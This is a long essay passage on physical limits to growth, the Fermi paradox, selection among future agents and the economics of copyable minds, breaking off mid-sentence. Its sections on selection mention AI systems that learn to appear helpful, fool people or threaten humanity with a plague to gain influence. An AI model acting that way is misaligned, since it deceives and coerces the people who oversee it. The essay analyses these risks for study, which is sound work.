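Almost all the energy that a civilisation uses ends up as heat, and a planet can only lose heat by radiating it into space. Physicists know how the radiation depends on temperature (it grows with the fourth power), so they can work out how much warmer a planet must get to shed a given amount of extra heat:

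ΔT = T₀ · [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is the present surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15 °C), F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 240 watts per square metre on average, and Q is the waste heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put Q at about 0.04 watts per square metre today. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap far more, about 2.7 watts per square metre.

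At the growth rate of the past sixty years, energy use would double ten times in a little over three centuries. Waste heat would then average about 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough on its own to warm the planet by between 11 and 12 °C. After thirteen doublings, the warming would be about 70 °C. Balbi and Lingam estimate that even at 1% growth a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

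Machines that produced a tenth as much waste heat for the same work would delay this warming by only about a century at the present rate of growth, enough time for energy use to double about three more times. Solar power adds less heat, because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that would reach the panels. But panels darker than the ground they cover reflect less sunlight back into space, so they still warm the planet somewhat.

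If whoever is in charge wants the Earth to stay habitable, energy use on its surface has to level off within about ten doublings, and any further growth has to happen in space. A superintelligence that didn't care about living things could let the planet heat up, since machines can work at temperatures that would kill us. Physical limits don't determine which of these will happen, but they do rule out a future in which energy use on the Earth grows indefinitely and people still live here as they do now.

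### The limits on computation

If the future belongs to minds that run on computers, the most important limit may be how much computing they can do. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The information about which it was can't simply vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. The minimum energy is

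E = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One watt can therefore pay for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second, and the Sun's whole output for about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷. In colder surroundings, each erasure costs proportionally less.

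Landauer's limit applies to fewer operations than people once believed. According to Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical step in a computer must dissipate at least this much energy. In fact, only steps that lose information must do so. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps, which lose no information, so in principle it could recover the energy it used. In practice, computers make errors and must erase bits to correct them. Landauer's limit therefore constrains a future civilisation, but we can't use it to say how much thinking a joule could support.

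Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, asked how powerful a computer weighing one kilogram and occupying one litre could be. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. If all of the kilogram's mass were available as energy, that would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd used a similar argument about entropy to show that the computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

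No one is likely to build the computer Lloyd describes. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, more than the Sun puts out. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach his limits. He thinks a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing about one bit per atomic nucleus, might perform around 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

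Some problems would probably be too hard even for Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, in which you have to work out the output of a vast network of logical steps from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently for every input. Nielsen wrote that the proof covers quantum computers too, but whether they could solve it efficiently is still an open question, although most experts expect that they couldn't. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for an input n bits long, Lloyd's computer could handle inputs of up to 193 bits in a year. The whole mass of the Sun, turned into such computers, could handle 294 bits in the same time. Running them for ten billion years would add only another 33.

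If the limits on computation also hold for quantum computers, some clearly stated goals are out of reach for any mind, however intelligent. These limits matter less in practice because they apply only to methods that have to work for every input. A superintelligence might need answers only for easy inputs, or might do well enough with approximations. Nielsen conceded that limits like these are "arguably not so interesting". He also noted that computer scientists have yet to settle most of the important questions about which problems are hard, so they may find more limits, perhaps including some that matter more.

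### A sphere of settlement

In 1998, Bostrom made a bolder forecast, about what a superintelligence will do and not just what it can't do. He thought we could predict with reasonable confidence that it would send out a wave of settlement in every direction, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

To support a forecast of settlement on this scale, we need to show that it is possible and that a superintelligence would want it. In their 2013 paper *Eternity in Six Hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argued that it is possible. In a later summary with Ćirković, they wrote that a civilisation with the right technology could use the resources of one solar system to launch settlement machines towards nearly every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. The machines would copy themselves from local materials on arrival, so each new system would need only a small and brief investment.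 A civilisation that started earlier could settle a larger volume and get there before its rivals.

The main obstacle to sending probes across the Galaxy is building them, not supplying the energy. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules. By a rough estimate, the Sun gives off enough energy in six hours to do this for 600 billion tonnes, which is more than a tonne for every star in the Galaxy. Real launches would waste some energy, and the probes would need a way to slow down on arrival, but a civilisation that controlled most of the Sun's output could supply the extra energy. The probes would have to travel for thousands of years or more and then reproduce themselves from raw rock, and nobody has yet built a machine that can do this.

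The argument that a civilisation would expand is instrumental convergence, the idea that more resources help achieve many different goals. It is strongest for goals that are large and have no end date. Competition might also push a civilisation to expand even if most of its members would rather not.

### The empty sky

If superintelligence leads to expansion, and other civilisations built it before us, we might expect to see them, but astronomers have found no trace of any. This puzzle is known as Fermi's paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) presents it as a conflict between two timescales. Probes moving at 1% of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years, which is less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

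How strongly this counts against Bostrom's forecast depends on how many civilisations came before us. If ten earlier civilisations nearby had reached superintelligence, each with a 30% chance of expanding, the chance that none of them expanded would be less than 3%. An empty sky would then be strong evidence that the chance of expanding is lower than 30%. But if there were no earlier civilisations, the sky would be empty whatever superintelligences tend to do. Since we don't know how common civilisations are, we can't tell from the empty sky whether they are rare or rarely expand.

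Vinge once suggested that alien civilisations exist but are so weird that we cannot interact with them. Bostrom disagreed, because he expected such civilisations to be spreading visibly through space. Physics supports Bostrom's view, because a civilisation that captures most of a star's light has to get rid of the waste heat, however strange its thoughts are. The star would dim and glow with heat instead, which would look odd to astronomers. A strange civilisation could stay hidden only if it used little energy or had some unusual way to dispose of heat. In 1998, Vinge said that intelligence tending to destroy itself would explain Fermi's paradox better than the singularity would.

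Several other explanations allow for many civilisations. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for intelligent civilisations generally, so that only slower-growing ones last. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist, and even overlap, without ever detecting one another. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that civilisations expand quietly, keeping most of their activity in efficient local centres and sending nearby stars probes and archives that need few resources. If so, Bostrom could be right about settlement even though we see no sign of it.

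Most of these explanations work only if they apply to almost every civilisation. If a thousand civilisations chose to stay small and one didn't, that one could still fill the Galaxy. A physical obstacle that stops every civilisation would meet this requirement, but a shared preference for staying small probably wouldn't.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes an explanation for why the sky looks empty even if some civilisations expand at enormous speed. It calls these civilisations "grabby". A grabby civilisation spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents new civilisations like ours from arising there, and dies out only if another grabby civilisation displaces it. Where two of them meet, they stop expanding.

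Hanson and his co-authors start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early. In a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, life must pass through several steps to become an advanced civilisation. Some of these, the hard steps, are so unlikely that they would usually take longer than a planet's lifetime. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life ought to appear on planets around them, far in the future. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that more than 99% of it should come after today, unless there are few hard steps and planets don't stay habitable for very long.

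Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. If they fill the universe within a few billion years, any civilisation that arises in unoccupied space has to appear before then.

Grabby civilisations also explain why we see no sign of them, provided that they expand fast. Suppose one starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90% of the speed of light. Its light reaches us after a billion years, and its settlers arrive about 110 million years later. People here could see it coming only during that interval. At 10% of the speed of light, we would have 9 billion years to watch it grow. So if expansion is fast, a grabby civilisation already occupies most of the places from which it could be seen, and no observers like us live there.

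Hanson and his co-authors fit this model to the evidence and estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. In this model, Bostrom's sphere would stop growing when it met another civilisation's.

The evidence for the grabby aliens model is thin. Its middle estimate of six hard steps comes partly from two facts about Earth. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which suggests about 12 hard steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain before it becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which suggests about 4. The model also assumes that some civilisations become grabby, so it isn't evidence that they do. It shows that the empty sky is compatible with rapid expansion, which removes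 one objection to Bostrom's forecast but isn't evidence for it.

One of its results makes expansion look less likely. Suppose quiet civilisations last about a million years and some of them turn grabby. If we expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, the chance of a quiet one turning grabby must be below about one in 10,000. Anyone who thinks our galaxy has had many civilisations like ours should therefore doubt that ours will expand.

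### A forecast that failed

The aestivation hypothesis, which Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković put forward in 2017, is a more ambitious attempt to use the limits of physics to predict what an advanced civilisation would do. They proposed that advanced civilisations have already spread through space and are now mostly inactive, waiting for the universe to cool, much as some animals aestivate, or sleep through a hot summer.

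Under Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. A computer must release this energy as heat, and the coldest heat sink available everywhere is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. This radiation is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will approach a final temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth could one day power more computation than the whole observable universe could if a civilisation used it for energy today.

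A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should therefore gather resources early, protect them, and wait. We wouldn't see it while it waited, because it would use almost no energy. Sandberg and his co-authors assume, among other things, that such civilisations arose long before us and are united enough to stick to a plan. They also predict that waiting civilisations would act to keep galaxies from losing matter, which astronomers could check.

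In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) found a mistake in the argument for the hypothesis. They accepted Landauer's limit but denied that a civilisation has to send its waste heat into the background radiation. Erasing a bit requires somewhere to put the disorder it contained, and any system that is not yet at maximum disorder will do.

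For example, suppose a civilisation has two large bodies, one hotter than the other. Until the two reach the same temperature, it can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the disorder into the cooler body. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the bodies were from that final state at the start, not on the temperature of the background radiation, so the civilisation loses nothing by starting now.

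Today's universe is full of such bodies, including stars and cold planets. Bennett and his co-authors concluded that a civilisation has no reason to wait until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the differences within it. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to control as much matter as it can. Under the corrected argument, civilisations should be busy and expanding rather than sleeping, so the empty sky needs some other explanation.

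Sandberg and his co-authors came close to seeing this. They noted that a civilisation could erase information by using an ordered store of something other than energy, but thought it would take work to make one unless one already existed "naturally untapped". Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied that such stores are everywhere. Their rebuttal is also uncertain because it uses a simplified model that leaves out much of how an expanding universe behaves, and they say a more realistic model might undermine both sides' conclusions.

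Both sides used the same laws, so the mistake did not come from unknown physics. Von Neumann made a similar mistake about the minimum energy needed for computing. In each case, capable people combined a true limit with a wrong assumption about how a machine would have to work. We should expect more mistakes of this kind in forecasts that go from "this is the most efficient method" to "this is what a superintelligence will do", because a superintelligence would be better than we are at finding other methods.

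### New physics

The physical laws behind these limits may themselves be wrong. Replying to Benford in 1998, Vinge wrote that at least some of the barriers we regard as immutable "may simply be misconceptions on our part."

Limits calculated from known physics have been wrong before. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years, because no energy source known at the time could have kept it going longer. He allowed that there might be unknown sources. The Sun is in fact powered by one, nuclear fusion, and is about 4.6 billion years old.

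But Kelvin's limit depended on an estimate of the available energy, and the law he relied on, conservation of energy, survived. Estimates of resources are generally less secure than laws, because a discovery can add to a resource without contradicting any tested physics. New laws can also add limits. Before 1905, nothing in physics ruled out travelling faster than light. Relativity did, and quantum mechanics later ruled out copying unknown quantum states.

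The conclusion that growth must end can also hold when estimates of resources are badly wrong. Kelvin was wrong by a factor of about 46, which is between five and six doublings. If a civilisation found a thousand times as much energy as we now think exists, it would gain only ten more doublings, or about 320 years at the present growth rate. Growth could continue forever only if the civilisation removed the limit entirely, for instance by travelling faster than light or creating energy from nothing. Sandberg and his co-authors admit that there may be unexpected ways around even well-tested physics, and say that little can be done about this. A forecaster can at least give that possibility a probability, which should be small for the light-speed limit and the conservation of energy.

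### What happens below the ceiling

The other weakness of physical limits, as we saw with energy use, is that they leave open almost everything that happens within them.

Trends often stop long before they reach a physical limit. Sandberg pointed out in his 1998 commentary that the world's population was no longer growing exponentially, and that most models projected it would level off. Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children as more children survived, and as they came to rely on pensions and had more access to education and family planning. Chislenko remarked in the same debate that futurists had extrapolated population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computing power, each time picking whatever was growing fastest just before it slowed down.

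Something similar could happen to a civilisation of superintelligences. If it had only modest goals, it might stop growing after five doublings, and no law of physics would make it complete the other 39. To predict that it will come near a physical limit, we need a reason to think it will keep growing when it could stop. For a single mind, that reason has to come from its goals, but if there are many minds, competition might keep them growing.

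## Competition and selection among future agents

A civilisation governed by a single mind stops growing if that mind decides to stop. If there are many agents and only some of them decide to stop, the others keep growing, and those that stopped become a shrinking share of the whole. This is selection, the process by which types that copy or expand faster come to make up more of a population. It might let us forecast how future agents will behave without knowing what most of them want.

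The argument needs four conditions:

1. The agents are of different types.
2. The copies or descendants of each type resemble it.
3. Some types grow faster than others because of those differences.
4. No authority stops the faster types.

If some types of agents keep growing faster than others for long enough, the fastest-growing types will make up nearly the whole population, whether or not anyone thinks that is good. An agent here could be a person, a machine, a company or a colony, and growth could mean more copies, more money or more territory.

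### How long selection takes

Suppose that one type grows by 10% a year and everyone else by 9%, and that the fast type starts as 1% of the population. The others outnumber it 99 to 1. Each year the fast type gains on them by a factor of 1.10/1.09, or about 1.009, so the two groups are equal after t years, where

(1.10/1.09)^t = 99

This gives t ≈ 503 years. The fast type does win despite its small advantage, but by then it has doubled about 69 times, and 44 doublings would raise today's energy use to the Sun's total output. If energy use grew in proportion to this population, it would reach that level after about 350 years, when the fast type was still only 20% of the total.

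Growth may therefore end before selection does. If every owner then keeps its share, the fast type stays at 20%. If agents can still gain resources from one another through war, trade or bankruptcy, selection continues without overall growth. A type that gained on the rest by 1% a year would go from 20% to 50% in about 140 years.

A larger difference in growth rates would change which type dominates much sooner. A type that doubled twice each time the others doubled once would go from 1% to half of the total in about 13 of its own doublings. So selection could determine which types dominate a fast-growing civilisation before it reaches physical limits, but only if some types grow much faster than others.

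To predict a winner, we also need one type to be faster whoever its rivals are. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that competitiveness may have loops, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. For example, male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types with different mating strategies. Each type does well against one of the others and badly against the third, so none takes over for good. Where there are loops, we can't name a winner even if all four conditions hold. The winner can also depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

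### The frontier in space

Twentieth-century models of space settlement mostly relied on guesses about what advanced civilisations would want. Some modellers assumed that life fills every niche, while the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that only societies that had given up aggression would last long enough to spread. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, tried to replace these guesses with a selection argument.

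In his model, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. The number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

G = R / (C · A)

where R is what the colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose that G is 2. Some colonists could then launch earlier, with fewer resources, and still found more than one colony each. Their descendants would get ahead and take the next oases first, and the frontier would soon consist of them. The same thing would happen again until G fell to 1, when anyone who hurried more would on average leave no successor. The frontier therefore moves at the highest speed that colonists can sustain, and they spend what they have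 on keeping up.

Seeds then multiply enormously at each oasis but also die in enormous numbers between oases, so tough seeds are very valuable. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger per light year raises that to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. Hanson calculated that a thousand of the toughest seeds would be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

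Surprisingly, Hanson's model also predicts that colonists with preferences already shaped by selection would not rush to leave home. In the two cases he could work out, they would launch nothing until growth at home had slowed, because until then waiting would let them launch more.

Hanson derived these results from fairly weak assumptions about technology, but he also assumed that colonists differ enough in their values, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine what happens at the frontier. He called these assumptions reasonable, though not the only reasonable ones.

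The model is less useful for the regions behind the frontier, which eventually make up most of the settled volume. Hanson predicted that few colonists would stay there and that those who did would be in a hurry to catch up, so a region that colonists had passed through might look like ours, with a lone living planet among unused resources. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had asked him on the Extropians list that March whether the interior would be left fairly untouched if each region concentrated its resources on its borders. Hanson doubted that it would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see. His later grabby aliens model assumes that the interior does not stay quiet.

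The forecast also depends on how many generations of colonists there are. *Space races*, a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, so selection acts over many generations. If they travelled 10 light years at a time, they would need 100 million generations to go a billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would go straight from home to very distant destinations, so there might be only a few generations. Selection would then have little opportunity to change the colonists, and the values of whoever launched the first probes would matter much more.

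### Losing what people value

Bostrom was more concerned with what selection would do to minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined two ways a rich and technologically advanced civilisation could lose everything we care about. In one, minds running on computers outsource more and more of their mental skills to standard modules, until no one is conscious. In the other, consciousness survives but humour, love, games and art disappear, because agents that only work outcompete those that take time off. These things presumably helped our ancestors survive and have children, but they may not always be an advantage. Bostrom argued that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy to control evolution could prevent these outcomes.

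*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process of this kind among companies and governments, which could start long before anyone settles another star. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, economies and states lose their main reason to serve people. A company that insists on close human oversight loses to one that doesn't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

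People could be disempowered without any AI system seizing power. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might keep a comfortable income but lose their say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, machines might bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

One objection is that governments can stop the faster types, and voters would presumably want them to. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies getting rich from AI will use their money to influence policy and public opinion. That is plausible, but it shows only that governments' authority could weaken. Governments have kept child labour and slavery illegal in many places where companies could have profited from them. But those laws protected people whose work the economy needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

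*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises an assumption that the account by Kulveit and colleagues shares with several others, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. AI needs chip factories, power stations and a great deal of money, so if it eroded the institutions that supply them, its progress might stall. Competition among companies would then favour those that could work without AI. Their forecast therefore depends on the economy holding together until machines can maintain it themselves.

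### One authority

We test the four conditions starting with the last. The main exception is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent any rival from arising. It could be a world government, democratic or not, or a single machine. Bostrom (2006) wrote in *What is a singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

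A singleton could stop selection without controlling everything. In Hanson's model, colonists waste their resources racing to empty stars because nobody can enforce a claim to one. An authority that settled those claims in advance and could enforce them would remove the reason to race, and could leave the colonists free in every other respect.

Hanson has long stressed how much depends on coordination. Replying on the Extropians list to a suggestion that advanced life would naturally come to prefer hiding to spreading, Hanson (2003) argued that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. Hanson (2008) was less absolute, writing that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Most living things coordinate only locally. Genes cooperate within a body, and animals within a group,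 but beyond that they mostly compete.

A singleton could hold off selection without controlling the whole universe. If it governed everything within our descendants' reach, it could do so until they met another civilisation, which in the grabby aliens model takes at least 200 million years. It might then have to compete, and could be at a disadvantage if it had spent the time limiting its own growth. Carlsmith accepts this but isn't very worried, because he thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no sign of aliens is that life is extremely rare.

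A singleton also has to prevent competition within itself. Its departments, colonies and copies could diverge, and those that got more resources would grow. The speed of light makes this harder to prevent, because news of a distant rebellion would arrive late. Carlsmith also warns that preventing competition may be worse than allowing it. An authority strong enough to suppress every fast-growing rival could be a tyranny, or could stagnate.

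If a singleton arises and lasts, we can predict almost nothing about what it will do from the selection argument, because it has no competitors to take advantage of its mistakes or extravagance. Its behavior will depend on its goals.

### Copying

Copying affects the first two conditions, variety and inheritance. Selection can only build on an advantage that descendants keep. Suppose 1% of the fast type in the example turn into the ordinary type each year, through copying mistakes or a change of mind. The fast type then grows 8.9% a year (1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089) and never catches up.

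Selection already acts on human cultures. The Amish, a Christian community in North America whose members have large families and avoid much modern technology, grew from around 5,000 people in 1920 to about 400,000 today. If they kept doubling every 20 years or so, they would outnumber other Americans in a little over two centuries. But that would require most of their children to remain Amish and keep having large families, and customs rarely stay the same for that long.

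Machines could copy themselves more accurately than organisms do, because computers can copy a file and check that every bit is correct. A type that copied itself without error would not lose its advantage through copying mistakes. But perfect copying would also stop new types from appearing. Selection could still act on the types that existed at the start, until every powerful agent was an exact copy of one mind.

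But a type that only makes exact copies of itself does badly when its surroundings change. AI systems have an advantage here because they can pass on what they learn. A copy of a trained system has all of its training, whereas a child doesn't inherit its parents' knowledge of French. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) studies how this kind of inheritance changes the speed at which a population adapts. The paper calls it Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals inherit traits their parents acquired. If useful habits spread this way, one type may also be able to copy another's habits without copying its goals.

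*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) separates two parts of the process by which AI systems would design their successors. The programs determine which new programs they produce. People, at least initially, determine how many descendants each program has, because they decide which systems get computing power. Plant breeders similarly control which plants reproduce, and they get roughly what they select for, which isn't always what they want. If people select AI systems that appear helpful, the descendants should get better at appearing helpful, but not necessarily at being helpful.

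People's influence could last even after they stop choosing directly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages that sometimes fail and that people can restore. An invented example shows the idea. Suppose that half of all years are good and half are bad, at random. In good years, AI systems that pursue their own ends triple in number, while systems aligned with people stay level. In bad years, nine in ten of the self-directed systems break down for good, but people repair the aligned ones, whose number again stays level. Because growth multiplies, we need the geometric mean of the two kinds of year:

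| Lineage | Good year | Bad year | Average growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | 3 | 0.1 | √0.3 ≈ 0.55 |
| All aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of each, every year | 2 | 0.55 | √1.1 ≈ 1.05 |

Only the mixed lineage grows, so selection can favour some alignment even though none of the systems cares about people. This happens only if people mostly repair the aligned systems and AI lineages still need the repairs. If people can't tell which systems are aligned, they repair both kinds equally, and the self-directed systems do better in good years and no worse in bad ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds that selection favours no alignment when people's accuracy in telling the two kinds apart falls below a certain level. A superintelligence might be good at fooling people and repairing itself, so both conditions look fragile.

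### Expanding first and spending later

The remaining condition is that some types grow faster because of how they differ. This may be false if we sort agents by their values. Carlsmith separates the labour in an economy from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the work serves the parents' values. He thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but human values need not be if capable machines act on them.

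If instrumental convergence holds, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants happy people would both begin by gathering energy and matter. If they do this equally well, their shares of the universe stay about the same until they start using those resources for their final goals. Selection would remove agents of either kind that start too early, but it wouldn't favour paperclips over people.

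*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gave this idea its usual name. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gains about as much. People could split into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep about 99% of all influence. Christiano credits this symmetry argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

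The physics of settlement gives the assumption some support, because racing costs very little compared with the prize. The fleet of probes that six hours of the Sun's output could bring to half the speed of light would need about ten days of it to reach 99%, and about five weeks to reach 99.9%. The Sun will shine for billions of years, so a civilisation that spent five weeks of its output on the race would still have practically all of it left for whatever it valued. (These figures leave out braking and damage from dust, both of which get worse with speed.)

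Putting off spending until it is safe helps an agent only if the competition eventually ends. If the agent always has a rival that spends less, it may wait forever. Unless something made its holdings secure, it would be under constant pressure to give up whatever it was saving for.

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Several come from people's weaknesses. People need air, food and a living planet, so an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten them with a plague, and they can't make the same threat to it. People also care about the present. If an AI with 1% of resources put everything into the long run, and people put in a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share would rise to about 9%. Some strategies work only for those who don't mind the consequences. An agent with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority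 has no equivalent threat, because it would lose most.

Copying a strategy also takes time, and it can come too late. For example, learning that a first strike was the best strategy does not help someone whose opponent has already launched one successfully.

Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's post. People make mistakes about what is good for them, and an AI that respects their short-term wishes will act on some of those mistakes. It might also be unable to use strategies too subtle for its users to approve. An AI that answers to nobody has neither problem. Christiano replied that by short-term wishes he meant something broad, such as wanting to gain flexible influence and stay in control of it. That would remove many of the mistakes, but people would have to trust machines with many decisions.

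Christiano thought the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to work from. He also thought a large majority would rarely have to rely on it, because the majority could stop a minority from doing something harmful. This would require the majority to act together in time.

### Locusts

Carlsmith worries most about agents he calls locusts, which want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. (During the talk he regretted the word because it makes these agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.) A locust arriving in a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people, or with paperclips, could not do the same without giving up its goal.

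The usual remedy for wasteful competition is agreement. Two civilisations using up resources in a race that both would rather avoid can gain by agreeing to slow down, if each can trust the other. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases. But a locust wants the race itself, so it has nothing to gain from slowing down. Others would have to prevent locusts from arising, or stop them while they were still weak. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of such intervention, despite the risk of tyranny.

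How much of an advantage locusts would have depends on engineering. If a few weeks of a star's output is enough to bring probes close to the speed of light, using the rest can make them only slightly faster, since nothing can travel faster than light. But if the first to arrive takes everything, a slight advantage could be enough to win.

The outcome also depends on whether defence beats attack. If a settled star system can hold out against much larger forces, a patient civilisation can keep what it reaches first and enjoy it, and the locusts would get only the places they reached first. If attack is easier, everyone has to keep arming, and a civilisation that spends its resources on happiness may lose them. Carlsmith remarked that people often tell him they are confident that war in space favours defence, which evidently surprised him. One reader of his talk put the chance that defence has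 the advantage at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Nobody has evidence to support a precise figure, because no one has fought such a war and we can't foresee the weapons.

We also don't know how likely locusts, agents that want to consume resources purely for the sake of it, are to appear. Carlsmith admitted that it was "a little cheat-sy" to pick the one set of values that others can't imitate, and nobody today seems to have such a desire. But selection wouldn't need to produce a pure locust all at once. Agents that value power a little for its own sake might do slightly better than agents that see it only as a means, and so might their descendants.

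### Behaviour, values and experience

If varied agents compete for a long time without a common authority, we can forecast some of their behaviour with fair confidence. The agents that control most of the resources will be good at getting and keeping them. They will settle unclaimed territory if doing so brings a net gain in resources, and will do little that slows their growth relative to their rivals.

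Their beliefs should also be accurate wherever mistakes would do them serious harm. For example, a gambler might bet everything on each toss of a fair coin, dividing the money between heads and tails according to how likely each seems, and get back double whatever was on the winning side. A gambler who thinks the chances are even always gets back exactly what was bet. One who is 90% sure of heads gets back 1.8 times the money after heads and 0.2 times after tails, so over many tosses the money is multiplied by an average of √(1.8 × 0.2), or 0.6, per toss. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* draws on a general version of this result, in which wrong probabilities reduce growth by a definite amount. Selection would quickly remove the second gambler, but it would not remove false beliefs that never affect a bet, and it might even favour some that help.

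This forecast is about abilities and would hold for agents with many different goals. We can say much less about their goals. If strategy-stealing mostly works, selection will change little, and the values that dominate the distant future will be roughly those that had the most power when the expansion began. If it mostly fails, locust-like values are more likely to win. To tell which will happen, we would have to know which exceptions to strategy-stealing matter in practice, and some of them depend on technologies that don't exist yet.

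It is harder still to predict whether these agents would be conscious, and what their experience would be like. Bostrom fears that competition would eliminate consciousness, which assumes that an equally capable mind could work without it and use fewer resources. Carlsmith thinks this is an open question, because perhaps any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thinking is conscious to some degree. In that case, even a world shaped entirely by competition would be full of experience. He finds it harder to believe that competition would preserve pleasure, or kindness to the weak. Cooperation rewards being good to those who can return the favour. Some people hope this will always be enough to sustain love and friendship, but it would not by itself protect the weak.

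## The economics of minds that can be copied

Competition would affect what minds earn. Skilled workers can ask for good pay today partly because they are scarce, and they are scarce because it takes about twenty years to raise and train one. If a fully trained worker ran as software, its owner could copy it in minutes and would then pay only for the computer, electricity and upkeep.

### Why pay would fall

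The argument has five steps:

1. Somebody makes another copy whenever a copy can earn more than it costs to run.
2. Each extra copy adds a little less to output than the one before, because the copies share the same land, buildings and machines.
3. Pay follows what an extra worker adds, so it falls as copies multiply.
4. Copying stops when pay has fallen to the running cost.
5. People who do the same jobs earn no more than the copies, since an employer can always hire another copy.

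Economists often describe production with the formula

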